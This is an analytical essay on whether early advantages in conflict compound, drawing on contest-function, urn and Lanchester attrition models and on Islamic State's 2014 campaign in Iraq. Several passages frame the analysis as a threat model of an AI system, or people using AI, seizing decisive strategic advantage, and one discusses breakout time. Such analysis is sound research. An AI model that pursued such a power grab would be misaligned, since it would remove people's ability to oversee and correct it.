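# Whether early gains in a conflict compound into decisive advantage, and what this implies for an AI power grab

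## What compounding means and when a contest is all-or-nothing

Gains in a conflict compound, or snowball, when what a side wins in one round improves its odds or increases its growth in later rounds. A side might win troops, territory, money or, in a contest over artificial intelligence (AI), computing power. Economists and military analysts have modeled conflict mathematically since the First World War. People who study the risks of AI have taken up the subject because of its implications for a power grab, in which an AI system, or people using AI, try to seize control that others have not granted.

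Iraq went through such a sequence in 2014. At the start of that year, Sunni insurgents west of Baghdad had far less firepower than the Iraqi army, which the United States had equipped. Many soldiers then fled the fighting around Fallujah, and the insurgents took the weapons they dropped, according to the Los Angeles Times report *ISIS weapons windfall may alter balance in Iraq, Syria conflicts* (2014). In June, Islamic State captured Mosul, the country's second-largest city, along with the stores of whole army divisions. Iraq's prime minister later said Iraq had lost 2,300 Humvees, which are American armoured vehicles, at Mosul, according to The Quint's *Dude, where's my Humvee?*. Some of the captured equipment no longer worked, but the group sent a lot of it straight into battle.

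In August Islamic State attacked the peshmerga, the forces of Iraq's Kurdish region, with artillery, tanks and armoured vehicles captured from Iraqi stores. One Kurdish fighter, quoted in Reuters' *Outgunned and untested for years, Kurdish peshmerga struggle* (2014), said that for every mortar round his side fired, a hundred came back. Within days Islamic State was 35 kilometres from the Kurdish capital. Amnesty International, in *Iraq: How 'Islamic State' got its weapons*, also says the group used the arms from Mosul to take other parts of the country. It is harder to say how much the captured weapons contributed to the Kurdish defeat, because the Kurds had also spread themselves thin and had seen little combat for a decade, and their own spokesman blamed negligence.

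Islamic State's advance in northern Iraq then stopped. American aircraft struck its positions, Washington began to arm the Kurds directly, thousands of volunteers joined them, and they retook two towns. The captured equipment changed hands again. A Kurdish general told The National that his men now had ten Humvees, twenty other vehicles and a howitzer that Islamic State had lost or left behind, and that they were using the Humvees to attack. In October 2015 The Washington Times (2015) reported an American military count of 23 villages liberated in four weeks. Amnesty International's *Taking Stock* (2015) records that Islamic State had meanwhile gained a good deal of ground in Syria, so the reversal was local at that stage.

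### From strength to odds

To reason about cases like this one needs a rule for how strength turns into victory. A contest success function is a formula that takes the strengths or efforts of two sides and gives each side's probability of winning. The most common version, which the economist Gordon Tullock devised for the study of lobbying, depends on the ratio of the two strengths:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

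Here x and y are the two sides' strengths, and p is the first side's chance of winning the round. The decisiveness exponent, m, sets how much an edge in strength affects that chance. Hirshleifer (2000) calls it the "decisiveness parameter" in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*.

Suppose one side has 60 units of strength and the other has 40. At m = 1 the stronger side wins 60 / 100, or 60%, of rounds. At m = 2 it wins 3,600 / 5,200, or about 69%. According to *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011), the contest becomes a pure lottery, in which strength makes no difference, as m falls towards zero, and the stronger side always wins as m goes to infinity.

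| Exponent m | Stronger side's chance at 60 against 40 | Its average gain or loss if the winner takes all 100 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 55% | −5 |
| 1 | 60% | 0 |
| 2 | 69% | +9 |
| 3 | 77% | +17 |
| 10 | 98% | +38 |

The right-hand column shows why m = 1 is a natural boundary. If the winner takes everything both sides hold, the stronger side ends with either 100 units or none. At m = 1 it ends with 60 on average, the same amount it started with. When m is above 1, resources flow on average towards the side that already has more, and when m is below 1, they flow towards the side that has less. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), which models contests with this rule for the spoils, therefore calls exponents above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those below 1 "poor-rewarding".

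All this takes the two efforts as given, but real opponents choose how much of their resources to put into fighting. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer contenders have reason to put in a larger share, and so often gain on richer ones. In his account, the richer side pulls ahead only when decisiveness is high enough.

Nor does the ratio have to be what counts. In an earlier paper, Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, set out a rival formula in which the odds depend on the difference between the two strengths:

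p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − y)))

The constant s has the same role as m in the ratio form. With s = 0.04, one of the values he plots, 60 against 40 again gives the stronger side about a 69% chance of winning. If both sides double, to 120 against 80, the ratio form with m = 2 still gives 69%, but the difference form gives 83%. So when two rivals grow at the same rate, their odds stay the same under the ratio form, while the leader's odds improve under the difference form. This matters for any race in which everyone is growing fast, because a larger absolute lead may or may not improve the leader's odds.

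Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit clashes on an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form to suit conflicts in which the loser has places to hide and the victor gets tired or distracted. A side that commits nothing is certain to lose to any opponent who commits something under the ratio form, but keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the prize, under the difference form.

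The available data do little to settle which formula is right for war, or what m is. Jia and Skaperdas found only a small body of estimates. The main collection of battles covers 1600 to 1989, but for the Second World War it records only the ratio of combat power, and the difference form cannot be fitted to a ratio. Compounding also makes estimation harder, because results on the battlefield change what the two sides then commit. A side that is winning easily may pull troops back, and a side that has lost hope may give up, so the forces committed are partly an effect of success as well as a cause of it. Most values of m in models of conflict are therefore assumptions, and a conclusion that holds for only one of them is suspect.

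### Feedback and damping

The contest success function covers a single round. What happens to a lead between rounds needs a second piece of mathematics, and the simplest version is

gap' = k × gap

where gap is the difference in strength between the two sides and gap' is the rate at which that difference changes. If k is positive, the gap makes itself grow, which is positive feedback. If k is negative, the gap decays, and the forces that shrink it go under the name of damping. The solution is gap(t) = gap(0) × e^(kt), so a growing gap has a doubling time of about 0.69 / k and a shrinking one has a half-life of about 0.69 / |k|. Take a lead of 20 units. With k = 0.1 per month it doubles every seven months and stands at about 220 after two years. With k = −0.1 it halves every seven months, and after two years fewer than 2 units remain.

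Captured weapons, new recruits and frightened neighbours who change sides raise k. Imitation by the rival, resupply up to some ceiling, overstretch and alliances against the leader have a damping effect that lowers it. If captures add 15% a month to a lead and damping takes away 5%, k is +0.1. If an outside power then steps in and damping rises to 25%, k becomes −0.1 and the lead shrinks, even though captures continue at the same rate. Nobody has estimated these numbers for Iraq in 2014, but a shift from positive to negative k fits what happened on the Kurdish front.

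When k is positive, the size of the initial lead has little effect on the eventual outcome, because a side that starts with half the lead reaches any given level only one doubling time later.

The equation's other property is that it widens any existing gap, which helps the side that is already ahead. At the start of a revolt or coup, that is normally the defender. The ratio formula has the same effect. A challenger with 10 units against the defender's 90 wins 10% of rounds at m = 1 but only about 1% at m = 2. A highly decisive contest therefore protects the incumbent until the challenger catches up, and helps the challenger only after that.

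Lightly armed insurgents could start their run because the army they met, though better equipped, would not fight. Jia and Skaperdas report estimates by Rotte and Schmidt, from the historical battle data, that are consistent with this. Better leadership is associated with a rise of about 45 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success, better morale with about 27, and a one-unit increase in the ratio of forces with only about 5. Historians coded leadership and morale knowing who had won, which may inflate those two figures, although other users of the data found no sign of a severe bias. Still, x and y in the formula should stand for effective strength, which a count of Humvees can measure poorly.

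### Three claims under one name

The equation for the gap has no ceiling. A real lead stops growing when the loser has nothing left to lose, or when the winner runs out of things that growth requires, and positive feedback by itself does not determine which comes first. That is one reason to be careful with the phrase "all-or-nothing", which people use for at least three claims:

- *Total outcome*: the contest can end only with one side holding everything.
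- *Steep odds*: the chance of final victory jumps from near zero to near one over a small range of starting strength.
- *Point of no return*: a state after which no available response by the weaker side changes the result.

Each can hold without the other two. If one player holds 60 tickets in a single-prize lottery and another holds the other 40, the outcome is total, because one of them will win the whole prize. But a 61st ticket raises the first player's chance only from 60% to 60.4%, and the other player can buy more tickets until the draw.

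In a two-party election, a small lead in support greatly raises the odds of winning. A party with the support of 53% of a large electorate on polling day is almost sure to win. But the loser keeps its seats and its supporters, and can win the next election.

A point of no return can occur on its own, as when two countries take a dispute over one island to a court that allows no appeal. After the judgment, the loser can do nothing about the island, but it keeps all its other territory. A slightly better legal case would have improved its chances only slightly.

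Hirshleifer notes that p in the contest success function can mean either the probability of winning an either-or contest or the share of a divisible prize. At 60 against 40 with m = 2, the stronger side may have a 69% chance of taking everything, or it may take 69% of the prize for certain. The curve is equally steep in both cases, but only in the first does the winner take everything. Hirshleifer treats the standard equations of military attrition, which Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, as the case where m is infinite and the larger force, after an adjustment for fighting quality, always wins. Odds cannot be steeper than that, but a battle that follows those equations may still decide the fate of only one province.

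Compounding can produce all three at once, which is probably why people confuse them. If a small lead reliably grows until the rival has nothing, the odds are steep and the outcome is total. There is also a point of no return if the rival's best response can no longer turn k negative in time. That last condition depends on who else might join in. In early August 2014, a calculation based only on Kurdish and Islamic State forces would have left out American aircraft, the main reason the front held. A model with only two sides will tend to place the point of no return too early when third parties have a motive to step in.

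### Decisive strategic advantage

Writers on AI usually call a lead that settles everything a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined it as a level of technological and other advantages large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The definition covers the size of the lead but not how the holder gained it. A single invention could provide such an advantage without any compounding, and a lead that compounded for years could still be too small to qualify.

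How large a lead must be to be decisive also depends on the state of the world at the time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than destruction, since the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

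Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, finds Bostrom's wording too broad to apply and proposes that the holder must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. This test depends on whether rivals can still catch up, rather than on whether the holder achieves total domination. Pimpale also requires a plausible political will to use the advantage, which Bostrom treats as a separate matter. His historical parallel is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some American hawks argued for a preventive war, but Eisenhower was appalled by the expected death toll, and the opportunity ended once Soviet bombers and missiles could retaliate. It is impossible to test whether the early arsenal would have been enough for domination, but the United States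 did have a very large lead that it did not convert into control and that then shrank.

The speed of compounding determines how long defenders have to stop a power grab. Suppose the attackers start with 1% of the defenders' strength and double it every week, while the defenders' strength stays the same. The attackers draw level in less than seven weeks, so a small early failure of defence could decide the whole conflict. If doubling takes a year, the defenders have more than six years to notice and respond. If damping outweighs the feedback, the attackers' foothold shrinks, and the early failure does no damage beyond the defenders' losses in that round. Pimpale poses the same question in terms of "breakout time", which is how long someone would need to control a superintelligent system before their advantage became decisive. A rogue employee might have control for a few hours, and the leaders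 of a military coup for a few days.

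## Models in which each win transfers resources

The equation for the gap leaves out luck, and a lead in it grows or shrinks smoothly. In a real conflict, the weaker side sometimes wins a round and is stronger afterwards. The simplest model that allows for this divides the conflict into many small rounds, and in each round one unit of strength moves from the loser to the winner.

Suppose two sides hold N units between them. If one side holds i units, the other holds N − i, and the ratio formula gives the first side's chance of winning the next round:

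p(i) = i^m / (i^m + (N − i)^m)

The contest ends when one side holds all N units. This is a version of the gambler's ruin problem, in which two gamblers bet one coin at a time until one of them is broke. The odds of each bet stay the same in the textbook version, but here they favour the side with more units when m is above 0.

### The odds of winning everything

Let V(i) be the chance that a side with i units ends up with everything. The next round takes that side to i + 1 or i − 1, so V(i) is the average of V(i + 1) and V(i − 1), weighted by the chances of a win and a loss. Rearranging gives

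V(i + 1) − V(i) = ((N − i) / i)^m × (V(i) − V(i − 1))

Each extra unit therefore raises the odds by ((N − i) / i)^m times as much as the unit before it did. Multiplying these factors together, from the first unit upwards, produces C(N − 1, k)^m after k steps, where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N − 1. A side with nothing has no chance and a side with everything has already won, so V(0) = 0 and V(N) = 1. That fixes the scale:

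V(i) = [sum of C(N − 1, k)^m for k from 0 to i − 1] / [sum of C(N − 1, k)^m for k from 0 to N − 1]

With N = 10 the coefficients are 1, 9, 36, 84, 126, 126, 84, 36, 9 and 1, which add up to 512. For a side that starts with 4 units, the numerator is the sum of the first four. At m = 1 that sum is 130, so the side's chance of winning everything is 130 / 512, or about 25%. Squaring the coefficients for m = 2 lowers the chance to 8,434 / 48,620, or about 17%. At m = 0 every coefficient becomes 1, so the chance is 4 / 10.

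| Exponent m | Chance of winning everything from 4 units of 10 | From 40 units of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 8% |
| 1 | 25% | 2% |
| 2 | 17% | 0.2% |

(Own arithmetic from the formula, as are the other figures for this contest.)

In every row, one side ends up with everything because the rules allow no other ending. This happens even at m = 0, where each round is a coin toss and gains don't compound, so a total victory in this model is not evidence of feedback.

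Feedback changes how steeply the odds depend on the starting position, and the number of small rounds matters just as much. For large N the odds depend almost entirely on the product m × N, so splitting the same stakes into twice as many units has about the same effect as doubling m. With 20 units and m = 1, a side that starts with 40% of the units wins 18% of the time, close to the 17% for 10 units and m = 2. With 5 units and m = 1, it wins 31% of the time. At the same m, the weaker side therefore has a better chance in a war decided by a few big battles than in one decided by a long series of skirmishes.

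The earlier boundary at m = 1 no longer applies. It arose because the stronger side staked 60 units to win 40. Here both sides stake one unit, so any m above 0 favours the stronger side on average.

A weaker side can also face long odds without compounding. If it has a fixed 40% chance of winning each round, however many units it holds, then starting from 4 units of 10 it wins everything only 7% of the time, compared with 25% when the odds compound at m = 1. Compounding helps the weaker side here because an early run of luck improves its later odds. With a fixed disadvantage, the luck averages out over many rounds and the disadvantage remains.

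Feedback also shortens the contest. When one side starts with 4 of the 10 units, the contest lasts 24 rounds on average at m = 0 and about 8 at m = 1. If the feedback ran backwards (m = −1), so that the smaller side was more likely to win each round, one side would still end up with everything, but a contest over 100 units would last more than 10^29 rounds on average. A proof that one side must eventually win everything is therefore of little use without an estimate of how long that takes.

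### Conquest and revolt

*Intervention and Peace* (Levine and Modica, 2016) models regional wars in a very similar way. It measures land in units of the resources on it, and at most one unit changes hands in each period. The more land a side holds, the more likely it is to win the next unit. The model covers only open country, since mountains can stop a stronger army.

They also give each side a "unit power", meaning how well it turns a unit of land into fighting strength. With such a factor added to the 10-unit contest at m = 1, a side with 4 units that fights 50% better per unit wins everything about 48% of the time, up from 25%. If it fights twice as well, it wins 65% of the time. The dividing line between likely winners and likely losers moves from half of the units to 40% in the first case and one-third in the second.

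In the gambler's version, a side that reaches zero is out permanently. In Levine and Modica's model, a revolt has a very small chance of winning back a piece of land, so total victory, which they call hegemony, lasts a long time but not forever. When successful revolts are rare enough, the side with the higher unit power holds everything most of the time, no matter who won first.

The evidence offered for the model is the share of years in which a single state ruled. One state ruled China for about 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, with five breaks, and ancient Egypt for 87% of 1,617 years, with two. These figures fit the model, but they mostly show that large states lasted, which good administration could also explain. They do not show whether each conquest made the next one easier.

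### Growth without elimination

Firms that compete for customers can all grow at once, and so can states that build up arms in peacetime. The loser of a round gains nothing but keeps what it had. The standard model of such contests is the Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing balls of two colours, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each colour's chance of gaining the next ball is its share of the balls in the urn, which is the ratio formula at m = 1.

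The shares eventually settle at a level that depends on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, by Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, starts from this known result. Early draws matter most, because each added ball changes the shares less as the urn fills. If the smaller side starts with 4 balls against 6, its final share averages 40% and is typically within about 15 percentage points of that. If it starts with 40 against 60, the average is the same, but its final share is typically within about 5 points of it.

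In the urn, the smaller side ends up with more than half the balls in about 25% of runs that start at 4 against 6, and in about 2% of runs that start at 40 against 60 (own arithmetic). Its chances of winning everything in the transfer contest at m = 1 are exactly the same. The feedback is also the same in both contests, but the loser might keep 45% of the total in the urn and keeps nothing in the transfer contest.

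Drinea and colleagues studied urns in which each side's chance of gaining the next ball depends on its number of balls raised to a power, which has the same role as m. When the power is below 1, the shares drift towards equality, and when it is above 1, one side's share goes to 100%. For an urn that started with 100 balls against 200 at m = 2, they calculated that the smaller side would have about 201 balls on average when the urn contained a million.

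*The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) gives a short proof of a stronger result: when m is above 1, one side gains every ball from some point on. The proof gives each side its own clock, so that a side with j balls waits a random time, averaging 1 / j^m, for its next one. The balls then arrive in the same random order as in the urn. At m = 2, a side that starts with one ball waits on average 1, then 1/4, then 1/9, and these times add up to about 1.64, so it would collect infinitely many balls in a finite time. Its rival would too, but not at the same moment. When the faster side gets there, the slower one still has a finite number of balls and never gains another. At m = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which have no finite sum, so neither side ends up gaining every later ball.

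The proof does not establish how soon this happens. Oliveira shows that once the urn is large, a side with 52% of the balls will almost certainly never slip to 51%. But the chance that the losing side still has a sizeable share after n balls falls only in proportion to n^(1 − m). Halving that chance takes twice as many balls at m = 2 and about a thousand times as many at m = 1.1. Drinea and colleagues ran the m = 1.1 case from one ball each to a million balls, and the chance that one side held more than 80% of them was still below 80%.

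How much the first win matters depends on how much the two sides already have. At m = 2, if each side starts with one ball, the winner of the first round also wins every later round in about 54% of runs (own arithmetic from a formula that Drinea and colleagues give). When Drinea and colleagues instead started each side with a thousand balls, the results after a million more balls looked more like their slow case at m = 1.1. According to *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023), the first winner in a very large urn is sure to win every later round if feedback grows faster than exponentially, but not if it grows exponentially or more slowly.

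The two sides may also differ in how strongly their gains feed back. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (Gottfried and Großkinsky, 2024) covers any number of sides, each with its own feedback rule. A monopoly results if even one side has strong enough feedback. By the argument from clocks, if only one side has an exponent above 1, that side eventually wins from any starting position, though this may take a very long time.

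The economist W. Brian Arthur made increasing returns famous with *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, each technology improves as more people adopt it, and small accidents can lock an economy into one that need not be the best. The usual example is VHS's victory over Betamax in home video. Arthur describes the result as "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies", which is a weaker claim than irreversibility. The urn with 100 balls against 200 illustrates the difficulty, since a gift of 100 balls would make the sides equal at the start, but it would take nearly a million once the urn holds a million balls.

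### When a balance of power survives

In the urns and the transfer contest, all resources also serve as weapons. In Hirshleifer's later *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995), rivals with no government above them instead divide their effort between producing income from the resources they hold and fighting to seize or defend resources. The chapter version (Hirshleifer, 2009) gives examples including Chicago gangs during Prohibition and male elephant seals.

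He finds that such a balance can last only if returns to fighting effort diminish strongly, which requires a low enough decisiveness exponent, and the rivals' incomes exceed the minimum they need to remain viable.

A simplified version shows why the threshold lies near 1. In it, both sides always put the same fraction of their resources into fighting, and the ratio formula then divides all resources between them. After each round, the ratio of their holdings equals the previous ratio raised to the power m, so a lead shrinks if m is below 1 and grows if m is above 1. At m = 0.5, a 60 to 40 lead, a ratio of 1.5, falls to 1.22 and then to 1.11. At m = 2, it rises to 2.25, then to 5.1, then to about 26.

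The second condition can fail even when m is below 1. If one side puts a 20% larger fraction of its holdings into fighting than the other, the holdings settle at a split of about 55 to 45 when m = 0.5, but about 84 to 16 when m = 0.9 (own arithmetic). The 84 to 16 split is stable in the model, but the poorer side may not have enough to live on.

Hirshleifer says that anarchy may dissolve into a more organised system, such as hierarchy, or into formlessness, which he calls "amorphy". High decisiveness therefore rules out the balance, but concluding that one side ends up with everything requires further assumptions.

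Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, places Hirshleifer's breaking point at a decisiveness above 1 and then questions whether such a point exists. Hirshleifer treats each group as a single decision-maker. Hausken lets individuals inside each group decide how much to contribute, so some can leave the fighting to others. Fighting and production then coexist stably even when decisiveness is high and income requirements are strict. As decisiveness rises, the balance gradually becomes easier to upset but does not suddenly collapse. The threshold therefore depends on how well a group can command its members, which makes it a doubtful guide to contests between loosely organised groups.

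### Effort, outsiders and rules

*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) allows rivals to adjust their effort as they win or lose, unlike the urn models and the transfer contest. Successive generations of players choose how much power to build. Power wears out, each further increase in the rate of building takes more effort than the last, and the difference form of the contest function determines who wins. Equality, rule by a few and dictatorship can each be stable, depending on the starting position and the number of players.

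Equality is unstable in large societies, which a two-sided model would not show. With n equal players, a little extra power raises a player's chance of winning in proportion to (n − 1) / n². This is 1/4 for two players and about 1/100 for a hundred. As n grows, the gain eventually becomes too small to justify maintaining power, so most players let theirs decay, and only a dictatorship or a narrow oligarchy remains stable.

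Levine and Modica added outsiders to their model of contests over land because the simpler version did not fit India or post-Roman Europe, neither of which had a single ruler for long. They attribute this to repeated intervention by outsiders who were safe behind sea, desert or mountains, and say that England in particular backed whichever side was losing on the continent. In the extended model, outsiders support a side once its land falls to some threshold. If the outsiders are strong enough and will help either side, no hegemony is stable.

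Outside intervention need not bring peace. Outsiders who step in only when a side is nearly beaten tend to produce a static front with skirmishes. If they step in earlier, the side they rescue may be strong enough to attack until someone rescues its opponent, and the war can swing back and forth. Levine and Modica cite Korea in 1950, where an American-led landing reversed the North's advance and the counter-attack's success brought China into the war.

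Nearly all of these models also keep the exponent m fixed, although a treaty, a law or a new weapon can change it during a contest. At m = 1, a side with 20 of the 100 units has less than one chance in a billion of winning everything. If new rules then reduced m to 0, its chance would be 20%. The leader can also try to change the rules, and has good reason to raise m.

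## Attrition equations with reinforcement

In the models so far, the winner of a round gains something, such as land or a unit of strength. A lead can also compound when neither side gains anything. In a gun battle, every soldier who falls stops shooting, so the side that loses fewer people at first also faces less fire afterwards.

The British engineer F. W. Lanchester put this into equations in 1914 articles, which he reprinted in *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916). M. Osipov published the same equations in a Russian military journal in 1915, and an English translation appeared as *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (Osipov, 1995). His translators think he worked independently of Lanchester.

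### The square law and the linear law

Call the two sides Blue and Red, and let B and R be their numbers of soldiers. If everyone can see and aim at the enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing:

dB/dt = −aR

dR/dt = −bB

Here a is the rate at which one Red soldier puts Blue soldiers out of action, and b is the rate at which one Blue soldier puts Red soldiers out of action.

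In Osipov's example, 1,000 soldiers fight 800 of equal quality, and each soldier hits 0.04 enemies on average per unit of time. In the first unit, the larger side loses 32 and the smaller side loses 40, which leaves 968 against 760. In the second, they lose 30 and 39. The gap between the armies grows by about 4% each time, from 200 to 208 to 217, even though both armies are shrinking. When a and b are equal, subtracting one equation from the other gives gap' = a × gap. This is the equation for positive feedback, with the kill rate in place of k.

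To find out how many soldiers the winner has left, divide the first equation by the second, which removes time, and integrate. The result is

bB² − aR² = constant

Under the square law, a side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its soldiers multiplied by the square of their number. In Osipov's example, 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally effective ones. Because 1,000² − 800² = 600², the larger side has 600 soldiers left when the last of the 800 falls. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, a set of lecture notes, points out that an army outnumbered three to one needs soldiers nine times as effective to match its opponent.

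Lanchester wanted to show why generals should concentrate their forces. Suppose 1,000 Blue soldiers fight a Red army of 1,000 one half at a time. Blue loses 134 soldiers destroying the first half and another 159 destroying the second, although the two armies would have fought to a draw if Red had kept its forces together. He also noticed that the draw is unstable, because "any advantage secured by either side will tend to augment".

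He contrasted this with ancient warfare, in which one swordsman could usually fight only one other and the surplus men had to wait. If the fighters are equally good, both sides then lose soldiers at the same rate, and 1,000 against 800 leaves 200. Catching the enemy in two halves brings no benefit, since Blue loses 500 men in beating the first half and meets the second on equal terms. Strength is now proportional to numbers instead of their square, which is the linear law. It also holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, because the same shots hit fewer people as the enemy thins out:

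dB/dt = −aBR

dR/dt = −bBR

With equal quality, the gap under the linear law neither grows nor shrinks.

Both laws predict a total outcome because they assume a fight to the death. According to *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, the defence analyst Joshua Epstein objected that the equations don't let an army withdraw or give up ground for time, and that they ignore how crowding limits the number of soldiers who can fire at one target. Osipov estimated that an army abandons a battle after losing about 20% of its men. In his example, the larger side would still win, with about 877 soldiers left, but the smaller side would retreat with 640 (own arithmetic). Osipov also found that an exponent of 3/2 fit his 38 battles better than the square law did, and Horwood, MacKay and Price found that air combat does not follow the square law.

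### Constant reinforcement

Now let r new soldiers join Blue each day and s join Red:

dB/dt = r − aR

dR/dt = s − bB

Arrivals exactly replace losses on both sides when R = r/a and B = s/b. If a = b = 0.01 per day and each side receives 5 soldiers per day, this balance point is 500 soldiers on each side.

The balance doesn't last if anything disturbs it. Suppose Blue starts with 520 soldiers and Red with 500. Red now loses 5.2 soldiers a day and receives 5, so it shrinks. Blue's losses then fall below 5 a day, so Blue grows and Red's losses rise further. Equal reinforcements don't affect the gap between the armies, which still grows by 1% a day and doubles every 69 days. Red has no soldiers left after about 390 days, when Blue has about 1,000 (own arithmetic, as are the other results below for armies of this kind). By then Red has received nearly 2,000 reinforcements, about four times its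 original army.

Without reinforcement, Blue would have destroyed Red from the same start in about 197 days, with 143 Blue soldiers left. With reinforcement, Blue still wins, but the war lasts twice as long and Blue ends with a much larger army.

A side that receives more reinforcements can start with fewer soldiers and still win. If Blue receives 6 soldiers a day and Red 5, the gap equation becomes gap' = 1 + 0.01 × gap. The two terms cancel when Blue is 100 soldiers behind, so Blue wins if it starts with 500 soldiers against 590 but loses if it starts with 500 against 610.

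Fowler (1995), in *De Physica Belli*, gives an exact solution for reinforcements that vary over time. In this case, a soldier who arrives after 69 days affects the final gap half as much as one present from the start, because the earlier soldier has had time to reduce the enemy's fire. Fowler also describes an earlier study of the battle of Iwo Jima, in which only one side received reinforcements. If Blue alone received 5 soldiers a day, it could start almost 500 soldiers behind and still win.

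Outside help can still save the losing side at any point before it is wiped out, but the later the help comes, the more soldiers are needed. At the start of the 520 to 500 war, a one-off reinforcement of just over 20 soldiers for Red would reverse the result. After 230 days, Red would need about 200.

### Recruits in proportion to strength

A larger army may hold more territory and draw more recruits from it. Suppose each side receives 2.5 soldiers a day from outside and also grows by 0.5% of its own strength. At 500 soldiers, each side still gains 5 a day, so the balance point doesn't change. But the gap between the armies now grows by 1.5% a day, the kill rate plus the growth rate, and doubles every 46 days. Starting with 500 soldiers against 520, Red lasts about 261 days instead of 390.

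Recruitment in proportion to existing strength hastens Red's defeat only in comparison with steady arrivals. If all recruits arrive this way, at the same rate on both sides, Red lasts 197 days, the same as with no recruits. The growth multiplies both armies by the same factor, so the gap between them widens faster, but their ratio changes just as it would without recruits.

The ratio can be studied directly. Write z for B/R. The square-law equations then give

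z' = bz² − a

and equal growth rates drop out. The ratio moves in Blue's favour whenever bz² is greater than a, which is the square law again, applied to one moment of the battle. J. G. Taylor's *Force-Ratio Considerations for Some Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare* shows that such tests still work when the effectiveness of weapons changes over time. In some cases, the first movements of the ratio are enough to predict the winner, even for someone who doesn't know the kill rates.

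Constant reinforcement is not always one of those cases. If Blue starts with 120 soldiers and Red with 100, and each side has 5 arrivals a day and a kill rate of 0.01, Blue's lead in soldiers grows by 1% a day and Red runs out of soldiers after about 390 days. The ratio of Blue to Red still falls from 1.2 to about 1.13 in the first six weeks, because five newcomers add proportionally more to the smaller army. An observer tracking only the ratio might therefore think Red was catching up.

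### Resupply towards a ceiling

In the model with constant reinforcement, a country sends the same number of soldiers each day whether its army is intact or nearly gone. Bellany (1999), in *Modelling War*, instead gives each side a ceiling, the largest force it can keep in the field, and lets resupply depend on how far the army is below it:

dB/dt = p(K − B) − aR

dR/dt = q(L − R) − bB

K and L are the ceilings of Blue and Red, and p and q are the fractions of the missing troops that they can send each day. Losses now increase the flow of replacements, which has a damping effect. Another chapter of the same lecture notes, *War Duration*, gives three conditions for a lasting standoff:

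- pq > ab, so the product of the resupply rates exceeds the product of the kill rates.
- pK > aL, so Blue's fastest resupply exceeds the losses that Red could inflict at its ceiling.
- qL > bK, which is the same condition for Red.

When all three hold, Blue settles at q(pK − aL) / (pq − ab), and Red's level follows by swapping the letters.

To see what the first condition does, take the 520 to 500 war again, with kill rates of 0.01. In one version, both ceilings are 750 and each side sends 2% of its missing troops a day. In another, the ceilings are 1,500 and each side sends 0.5%. An army of 500 receives 5 soldiers a day in both, as before. With equal rates on the two sides, the gap grows at the kill rate minus the resupply rate:

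| Resupply rate | pq compared with ab | Change in the gap | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% a day | 0.0004 > 0.0001 | −1% a day | Both sides settle at 500 |
| 0.5% a day | 0.000025 < 0.0001 | +0.5% a day | Red runs out after about 780 days |

The countries in the second version have twice the capacity, but their resupply responds too slowly to losses. Constant reinforcement is the extreme case, in which resupply doesn't respond at all.

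The other two conditions concern capacity. If Blue's ceiling is 750 and both resupply rates are 2%, a Red ceiling of 1,200 produces a standoff with Blue at about 200 and Red at about 1,100. Once Red's ceiling reaches 1,500, Blue's level falls to zero. Blue's survival now depends on how much each country can sustain, rather than on a small lead at the start, as it did with constant reinforcement.

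Bellany concludes that stalemate is the normal state of modern war and that wars tend to last longer than at least one participant expected. By contrast, he suggests, the Falklands War of 1982 was short because distance made it hard for both Britain and Argentina to resupply their forces. His evidence is Voevodsky's data from five American wars, in which each side's strength rose and then levelled off. *War Duration* points out that Bellany's equations produce this curve only for the two armies added together, and only if both have the same resupply rate and the same kill rate. The match is suggestive, but strength would also level off if a government capped its commitment.

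A standoff in the model can still end if one side finds it unbearable before the other does, or if one side attacks the enemy's supplies instead of its army. In the version with ceilings of 750, suppose Blue's air raids cut Red's resupply rate from 2% to 1.5%. The standoff then settles at about 560 for Blue and 375 for Red, instead of 500 each. If the rate falls to 1%, Red can no longer hold out. Bellany sees the Gulf War of 1990–91 and the Kosovo War of 1999 as the culmination of this approach, and says that using force on the battlefield was a formality in the Gulf and unnecessary in Kosovo.

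### Four patterns

Wozencraft and Moose (1987), in *Characteristic Trajectories of Generalized Lanchester Equations*, combined aimed fire, area fire, steady replacements and losses in proportion to a side's own size. Bellany's model is a special case, because p(K − B) amounts to a steady inflow of pK and a self-imposed loss of pB. They found that a war between two such forces can follow only four patterns, depending on how many balance points exist at which both sides still have troops:

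| Balance points | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| None | The war runs in one side's favour, and the other can win only by starting with enough force to finish first |
| One, unstable | A dividing line separates the starts from which each side wins |
| One, stable | The war ends in a standoff, unless one side starts with overwhelming force |
| One of each | Some starts lead to a standoff and others to victory |

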